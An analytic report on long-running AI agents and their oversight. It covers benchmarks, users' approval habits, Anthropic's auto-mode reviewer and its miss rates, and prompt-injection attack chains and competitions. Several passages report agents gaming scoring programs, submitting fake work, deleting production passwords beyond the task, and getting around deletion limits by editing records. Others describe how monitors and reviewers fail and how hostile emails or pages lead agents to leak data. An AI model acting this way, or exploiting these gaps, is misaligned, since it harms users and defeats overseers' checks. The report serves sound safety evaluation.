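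Cursor also used agents for a more ordinary job, moving its own editor from one interface framework to another. Over three weeks, they added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. The new version passed Cursor's automatic checks, but Lin writes that it still needs careful review. Reading the added lines alone at 500 an hour would take one person 532 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

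### A weakened signature scheme and a proved conjecture

In research, too, checking a result can take longer than finding it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength.

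Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. One researcher worked with the model over a week. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several agents ran in a sandbox with mathematical software and published research. One agent rejected the decisive idea as unworkable, but another pursued it, and the two eventually agreed.

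The model then wrote a program that carries out the whole attack, so people could test it by running it. Anthropic consulted academics and told HAWK's designers in June, a month before it published the result. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also reported the weakness.

A second result in the same article was much harder to check. Mythos Preview also improved the best known attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The attack would take far too much computing to run, so people had to check the reasoning instead. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers who were not experts in cryptography needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

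The AES run was also more independent, but it wouldn't have got far without a person. The model at first gave up on the problem as too hard, and a researcher told it to try anyway. Over the next three days the researcher sent three more substantive messages, all insisting on something difficult and worth publishing. The messages contained no cryptography, but they kept the agents from settling for an easier target, which the model proposed at one point.

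Software can do much of the checking in mathematics. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which two computer scientists had posed about 18 years earlier. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree *d* whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one variable must have an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*, however many variables there are. The proof gives a bound of roughly 1/*d*⁶ (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

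PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that PSI's system ran on the company's own infrastructure with a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. PSI doesn't say how much the run cost. Its staff had built the system beforehand and chosen a famous, precisely stated problem. The proof uses ideas from earlier mathematicians. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed and how much the model did.

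Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted the result. It would reject a faulty argument from an agent, however persuasive, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the formal version. Four computer scientists who had proved a special case in August also went through the proof and wrote an exposition of it. Aaronson hadn't yet worked through the proof, but he trusts it because Lean certified it and experts have understood it.

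Aaronson had been surprised not to find the conjecture in a large collection of AI-solved problems OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, and he assumed OpenAI had tried to solve it. If so, OpenAI's failed attempt is missing from the public record, which includes only the success.

### Tests that also count failures

Suppose 200 teams each give an agent a hard problem for a weekend, and 5% of the agents solve it. If only the successful teams write about it, readers will see ten successes and no failures. Estimating the success rate requires a fixed list of tasks and a record of every attempt.

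The Remote Labor Index is a list of 240 freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver finished work. People then compare the work with a professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

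When Yue, Wang and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models can probably do better, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision.

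The rise up to July was very fast, but some of it came from better working arrangements. In the July tests, a second agent inspected each delivery as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, three times the limit for the other models, and each agent had 24 hours.

At July's best success rate, someone who left ten such projects running overnight would find one or two acceptable results in the morning. Even with a much better agent, they would still have to work out which results were acceptable, because software can't yet do that reliably. 新智元 reports that automatic grading overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold when the Center for AI Safety tried it in July. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model.

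METR measures something different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve that can be written as

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*,

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

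Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and *b* is set to 1 for illustration. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 40 hours, an 80% chance at 10 hours and a 99% chance at about 24 minutes. For someone who won't check the result, the relevant horizon is therefore much shorter than the 50% horizon reported in headlines.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 40-hour horizon might need only a few hours for a task of that length. Carlini's two-week run doesn't mean that his agents had a two-week horizon, since 16 of them shared the work and he kept improving their tests.

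Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had warned that its earlier tasks couldn't give reliable figures above 16 hours, and the update adds much longer ones. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about one human work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

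But the agents did much worse on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the case reports, in which the agents could nearly always test their own work.

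There are also technical reasons to be cautious about the horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Agents also sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes for this reason on tasks of more than eight hours in METR's previous set.

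Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models a month later, including the two newest, and that none reached the standard it expects of an employee. An agent can do most of a job and still need someone to find and finish the rest.

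### Which successes needed the user's own machine

The longest and most expensive of these runs had nothing to do with anyone's personal computer.

| Case | Where the agents worked | Running time | Reported cost | What the task required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a new Mac | Steinberger's own machine | Under an hour | Part of a $200 monthly subscription | The machine, its settings and a backup disk |
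| Nuro's overnight run | Nuro's development systems | 7 hours | None given | The company's code and driving evaluations |
| C compiler | Containers without internet | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Test suites and GCC |
| Browser | Cursor's large machines | About a week | None given | Web standards, reference images and code libraries |
| HAWK | A sandbox | 60 hours | About $100,000 | Published research and mathematical software |
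| Aaronson-Ambainis | PSI's own infrastructure | Into the third day | None given | Earlier mathematics and Lean |

Only the first job in the table had to run on the user's own machine, because the agent was working on the machine itself. Steinberger's keychain job and his requests to change Mac settings had to run on his machine for the same reason. But an agent in a container could have converted his blog posts using a copy of that one folder, and Steinberger could have compared the result with the original before replacing anything.

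Nuro's agent needed private code and data, so an empty container wouldn't have been enough. But it didn't need an engineer's mail, browser profile or personal files, and a company can copy a project and its evaluation data to a separate machine. One of Gusto's unattended jobs compiles daily notes from GitHub, Slack and the work tracker Jira. It needs access to those accounts, but permission to read them, and to write the notes in one place, would probably be enough.

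Preparing a separate environment takes time, which matters more for short jobs than for long ones. Two hours of preparation are trivial before a two-week run, but they would use up the time Steinberger saves in two days. He would have little reason to build an environment for a 20-minute conversion unless he could reuse it. Access to the whole computer therefore saves the most preparation on small, varied errands. A separate environment adds little time to a run of several days, when nobody is there to notice a mistake.

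## How well people and automated checks review agents' actions

A user who stays at the computer can review each of an agent's actions, but one who starts a long run and leaves needs something else, usually a second model, to stop dangerous ones. Either reviewer can be judged by its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks. A reviewer can get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false alarm rate of zero by allowing everything, so neither rate means much without the other.

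### What users approve and what they refuse

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show that. If one in 1,000 requested actions is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Someone who approves 97% refuses thirty times as many actions as the perfect reviewer, and could still approve every dangerous one.

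The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans. A plan describes a whole task in ordinary language before the work starts, while a permission prompt usually shows a shell command mid-task. The difference suggests that people are willing to refuse when they understand what they are refusing. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

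Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to review commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, though it isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs whatever code it is given, so someone who approves every Python command in order to run tests has also approved a script that deletes the home folder.

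Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Records from outside Anthropic suggest that users mostly correct agents after they have acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their agent logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed in 45.7% of turns. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for a badly written function, which it can rewrite, but not for an email it has already sent.

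People who review only the finished work may also review it less closely. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote virtually all the code, compared with 56% in sessions where they wrote some of it themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been better in the first group of sessions, or users may have checked it less closely. The first explanation is harder to believe because a scanning tool found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in that group as in code that people wrote alone.

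### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users oversee agents, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. A person who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step instead. Once they stop approving steps, interrupting is the only way to intervene before the agent finishes.

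The same figures are also consistent with a loss of oversight. The share of sessions without approvals doubled, and experienced users still let 91% of turns run without interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that these users "don't intervene much more often". The increase of four percentage points in interruptions could come from a few attentive people, while many others start a task and leave it unattended.

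Users' reasons for interrupting Claude don't support a strong claim about safety either. According to Anthropic's model-based classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most interruptions seem intended to get the work done. A person watching the screen also probably can't stop a deletion that takes one second, though they can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach.

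Anthropic mentions two other explanations for the trends. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users started with close supervision whether they wanted it or not.

Part of the rise could also come from casual users dropping out of the data rather than from people changing their habits. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so a person had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use the agent this often may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

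People also seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. In a sample of about a million tool calls from software that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures come from a model's classifications, which tended to overstate human involvement. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible.

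Researchers can't tell from any of these records which interpretation is right, because the records don't show which actions were dangerous or how many of those someone stopped. To measure that, researchers have to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

### What 1,053 testers let through

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

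The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers had caught the 116 commands auto mode missed at the same rate as the other commands, they would have stopped about 16 of them. They stopped six, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

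In the earlier example, approvals cost $33 a day to guard against an expected loss of $100. At the testers' rate, approvals would prevent only $13.60 of that loss. A reviewer that stops 89% of these commands would prevent $89, if it caught real accidents as often.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said that the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

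The result is large enough to hold up against some serious objections, but the exact percentages probably don't apply to ordinary work. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, which gave them less reason to be careful. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or more eager to finish. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which overeager actions often aren't, so real cases could be harder for both people and the model. A developer working on their own company's database would surely do better than 13.6%, but would need more than six times that rate to match auto mode.

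Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the article that announced auto mode as the default, and it sells a product that people use more when they don't have to stop to approve actions. It hasn't said how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, auto mode's 937 blocks are mostly repetitions, and another set of commands could give a very different rate. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate for either reviewer, so the comparison shows only how well they catch harmful commands.

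Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through the other 11% of the commands. Someone who stops reviewing because a model does it well may be exposed to more such missed commands than before if they also let the agent do more.

### How auto mode decides

When the fixed rules in Anthropic's auto mode don't settle whether an action may go ahead, the reviewing model checks it in up to two stages. It first reads the conversation, with instructions to block the action if in doubt, and gives only a quick yes or no. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the model gets the same text again with instructions to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning. The second stage can also reuse most of the computation from the first because the input is almost identical.

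The reviewer follows more than twenty rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and it treats anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't authorized a repair. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer is supposed to judge what the script does, not just the command that starts it.

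Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, as well as the tool results, from what the reviewer sees. An agent might otherwise use its explanations to persuade the reviewer that the user had implicitly agreed to an action. When Anthropic restored the explanations and tool results, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results reduced misses further, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

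Withholding information makes some actions harder for the reviewer to judge. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Some later changes restore part of the missing context. For instance, auto mode now checks whether a repository is public before the agent sends code to it, and whether there is unsaved work before the agent runs a command that would discard it. It is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

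A similar problem arises when one agent gives work to another. In the second agent's conversation, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's, so an action the user never asked for would look authorized. Auto mode reviews the handoff before it happens, while it can still compare the instructions with what the user wrote. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results come back. A separate filter looks for planted instructions in what the agents read.

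### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic published the first measurements of this design in March 2026. They show what each stage contributes.

| Test | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

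In a session with 200 actions, the first stage alone would block about 17 harmless ones, while the two stages together would block about one. That makes long runs practical, but the second stage also overturns some correct decisions to block. The miss rate on the real overeager actions more than doubled when it was added.

The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses in 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The sample also isn't random, because it comes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might well be harder for a model to catch too.

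The false alarm rate rests on far more data, but even a low rate can make most blocks mistaken. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At the March rates, auto mode would block 83 of those and miss 17. It would also block about 400 harmless actions, so roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. Most would require only a retry, because the reviewer gives its reason and the agent looks for another way. But users who learn that blocks are usually mistaken may develop approval fatigue again and override them without much thought.

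Anthropic examined the misses and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as agreement to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier code change, but hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each revision outweighed its benefits.

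Users can make such judgments easier by saying what the agent may touch. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the request spelled out the limits. Claude Code took overeager actions in 17.1% of the scenarios when the limits were left out and in none when they were stated. In one scenario, when asked to tidy up a folder, it deleted the only copy of a set of production passwords along with the trash.

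Auto mode was off in these runs, so they measure how often the agent oversteps, not how often a reviewer catches it. But an explicit limit in the user's message should help the reviewer too, since it reads those messages. Across four products, Qu and colleagues found that the same model could behave very differently depending on the product around it. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, while Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%.

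Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a big improvement on bypass mode but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approves every action. Results from the 1,053 testers suggest that few people do that for long. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic has since also given the reviewer more information about its surroundings. The reviewer's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on invented attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had spent two weeks inserting into records of real coding sessions. Among attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence of a real improvement, but the attacks were deliberately malicious, and Anthropic hasn't published a new figure for ordinary overeager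 actions.

### When the request is vague or the danger is out of sight

Auto mode did much worse on the hardest published test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine tasks such as canceling old computing jobs or deleting unneeded files. Many were vague about what the agent should act on. A typical one asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people had jobs with similar names. Every request had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch.

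The agent took 142 actions that went beyond these lists, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81%. Of these, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode normally allows without review. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the records instead, with the same effect. Among the actions that the reviewing model did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the lists and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

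This doesn't contradict the 17%, as Ji and colleagues also say. Anthropic collected overeager actions that somebody had noticed in ordinary work, while this test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without those jobs the miss rate would be 64%. A real company is also less likely to keep its live job list as a text file in the project folder. The test dates from April 2026, before many of the later changes.

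Auto mode let almost everything through when the agent chose a single wrong target, and it caught somewhat more when a command affected many things at once. Canceling one job looks routine even if the job belongs to a colleague. Overall, the agent safely completed only 32.8% of requests in auto mode, up from 29.7% with the same model in bypass mode. Making a vague request more specific probably protects the user more than auto mode's review does.

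A command that looks normal can also mislead a reviewer. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project that defines it. Auto mode's reviewer can judge a script that the agent has just written, because the script is part of the agent's actions. It doesn't get the contents of an existing script, because those would reach the agent as a tool result, and auto mode removes tool results from the reviewer's input.

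In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 102 tasks in which a harmless request led the agent to run a project tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage. The reviewer was another company's model instead of Anthropic's, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than its current performance. But even a better model couldn't tell a dangerous task from its safe twin if it received the same text for both.

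As an alternative, they built a reviewer that lets the command run before judging it. Their program saves a copy of the environment, runs the command without network access, and gives the reviewing model a short report of which files changed and which connections the command tried to make. If the model rejects the command, the program restores the copy. Replacing auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code with this one cut the share of tasks that ended in damage from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and the same reviewing model. It blocked 2% of the safe twins.

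Asking a model to predict a command's effects worked much less well. This prevented about as much damage but also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, apparently because the model's predictions were always uncertain. With information about what a command actually did, the model could block harmful commands while allowing more of the safe ones.

Wu and colleagues designed both the reviewer and this set of tasks, so an independent group should repeat the test. Restoring a copy can't take back an email or undo a change on another company's server, and a hostile program could detect the test and delay its attack. The approach suits actions that stay on one machine, but good backups already reduce the harm from those.

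OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists a different limitation, which is that the company's reviewer judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox. If an agent deletes the user's own source code inside the project folder, the reviewer does not check the deletion. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison for this reason.

### Harm in sessions that Anthropic flagged

All of these tests use dangerous actions that somebody selected or invented. Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action and on the severity of any harm, from 0 for an easily reversible change to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company.

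Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This severity range includes deleting rows from a live database. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose there are 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and 63 of each end in serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked command looks suspicious even though it did nothing, the share is 2.4%. Auto mode would seem more than twice as safe, although the two modes were equally harmful. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the share of all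 sessions in each mode that end in serious harm.

People also chose which mode to use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began as a research preview and became generally available only on July 10, after the period this comparison covers. Its early users may have been more skilled. Some of them went back to manual approval for sensitive work, as the engineers at Nuro and Gusto did. If the riskiest jobs stay in manual mode, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review them well.

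Even in a session with manual approval, a person may not have reviewed the harmful action. Many users have written approval rules so broad that a harmful Python command could run without a prompt. Anthropic's comparison can fairly count this against manual approval as people actually use it, but it wouldn't show that a user had read the command and wrongly approved it.

The grading adds more uncertainty because a model has to judge from the text of a session how bad the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Auto mode's reviewer most often goes wrong on the second question. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will count some unauthorized harm as requested. This could happen more often in the auto mode sessions, because another model had already judged the remaining harm to be authorized. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or any check of the grades against human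 judgment.

The comparison agrees with the experiment on the testers, and people who miss most dangerous commands in a test are unlikely to catch most of them at work. But 6.3% against 2.4% is weak evidence of how much safer auto mode is, and the comparison also leaves out any harmful session that the safety systems failed to flag. Monitoring at other companies has had gaps too. In October 2026, METR reported finding some in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

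## Security tests and recorded attacks

A reviewer that stops most careless commands may still fail against an attacker, who can choose what the agent reads and keep rewriting it until the attack works. Researchers and vendors have tested many such attacks. Records of attacks on real users are scarcer, and most involve malicious software that somebody installed.

### From a hostile email to a leak

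Suppose a user asks an agent on their laptop to summarize the morning's mail and answer anything urgent. One message looks like a newsletter but includes a passage written for the agent, which asks it to send private information to a stranger. Four things have to happen before a key leaks:

| Step | What makes it possible | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text reaches the agent | Permission to read mail from anyone | Reading only mail from known senders |
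| The model treats the text as part of its job | No permission; the email and the user's request share one prompt | Training or a filter, neither of which is certain to work |
| The agent opens a file that contains a key | Permission to read files the task doesn't need | Access to the mailbox only |
| The agent sends the key to the attacker | Permission to send mail or use the network | Approval of each outgoing message |

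If any step fails, the key stays on the laptop. The user can't control the model's judgment but can remove any of the three permissions, which is the idea behind the lethal trifecta.

An attacker can also choose a goal that needs fewer permissions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the analysis of a public attack competition, describes a scenario where a fake marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The agent needs only permission to read and change the mailbox, and nothing leaves the computer. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed it.

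A hostile webpage works in much the same way, except that the attacker doesn't need the victim's address and has to wait for an agent to visit. The attacker may not own the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that instructions can be embedded by a site's contributors as well as by its owner. If the agent has long-term memory, the attack can also span two sessions. The agent might save the planted text as a fact about its owner on Monday and act on it on Friday, when no hostile message is open.

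### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, produced the most favorable measurement of current coding agents. It tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026, in 72 scenarios with planted instructions, and ran each scenario ten times. An attack counted as successful if the agent's action could have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking data or enabling fraud. Trajectory Labs did not share the scenarios with Anthropic.

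| Agent | With automated review | Without review or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% for each model | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts without automated review and 42 with it, a drop of about 69%. The Claude results provide almost no evidence of what automated review adds, because so few attacks worked without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could easily be luck.

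Trajectory Labs connected both products to the browser through its own tool, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the models rather than the complete products. The missing safeguards may matter more for OpenAI, because its model failed more often on browser tasks than on text. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

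Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so its tests may have favored the newer Claude models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks that beat robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way around. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, attacks designed for it would probably fail against them even if the newer models had weaknesses of their own.

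Running 72 scenarios ten times each also provides less evidence than running 720 different scenarios once, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. Suppose attacks always work on an agent in 2% of all possible scenarios. A test with 72 randomly chosen scenarios has a 23% chance of including none of these, however often each scenario is repeated. With 720 different scenarios, the chance is about one in two million.

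Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent trials:

*effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of repeats per scenario, and *r* is the correlation between repeats, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). With 720 attempts, ten repeats per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, there are about 131 effective trials. The true failure rate could then be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.4% if all the attempts were independent and about 4% if the repeats always agreed. We can't estimate the correlation from these results because every attempt had the same outcome.

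### When attackers can keep trying

Trajectory Labs' scenarios did not change in response to the agents, but a real attacker can revise a failed attack and try again. Participants in the public competition could do this. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They succeeded 8,648 times and at least once against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

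These rates don't directly measure a user's risk. The models are now old, and most of them ran without their usual reasoning step. Unlike a real attacker, who normally has neither advantage, the participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers hadn't run out of ideas when the competition ended.

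A fixed test can't show how long an attacker would need to find a working attack, or how many users it would then affect. Suppose only one in 1,000 new attacks gets past an agent. An attacker who tries 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If that attack works half the time on other people's agents, sending it to 10,000 users would compromise about 5,000 of them, even though the success rate in a test of new attacks would be 0.1%. Reuse on this scale is plausible, since *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes attack patterns that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several model families.

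Fixed tests also get easier over time, because vendors can train their models on known attacks. CAISI had concluded from earlier experiments that tests need to adapt as defenses improve. Software can do some of this adapting. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites failed attacks and keeps the versions that change which tools the agent uses. On a standard set of tasks with GPT-4.1, it outperformed a method without this feedback by 33%.

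Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams demonstrated four different attacks on AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets ranged from Claude's browser extension to agents' stored memories. None of the demonstrations was an attack on users.

In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hostile material could get Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode with Opus 5, one of the models that had resisted all 720 attempts. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) notes that his success rates of 60% to 80% come from groups of only five runs. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but even one success shows that Opus 5 doesn't resist every kind of attack. Willison (2026) accepts a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never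 followed an instruction planted by the attacker. A test limited to planted instructions would therefore miss this attack.

Even before Rehberger's finding, Willison had asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He suggested a case in which a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions call for a helper program that steals data, and he isn't sure how any version of auto mode could catch it. He had predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026 and wrote that he would like to be wrong.

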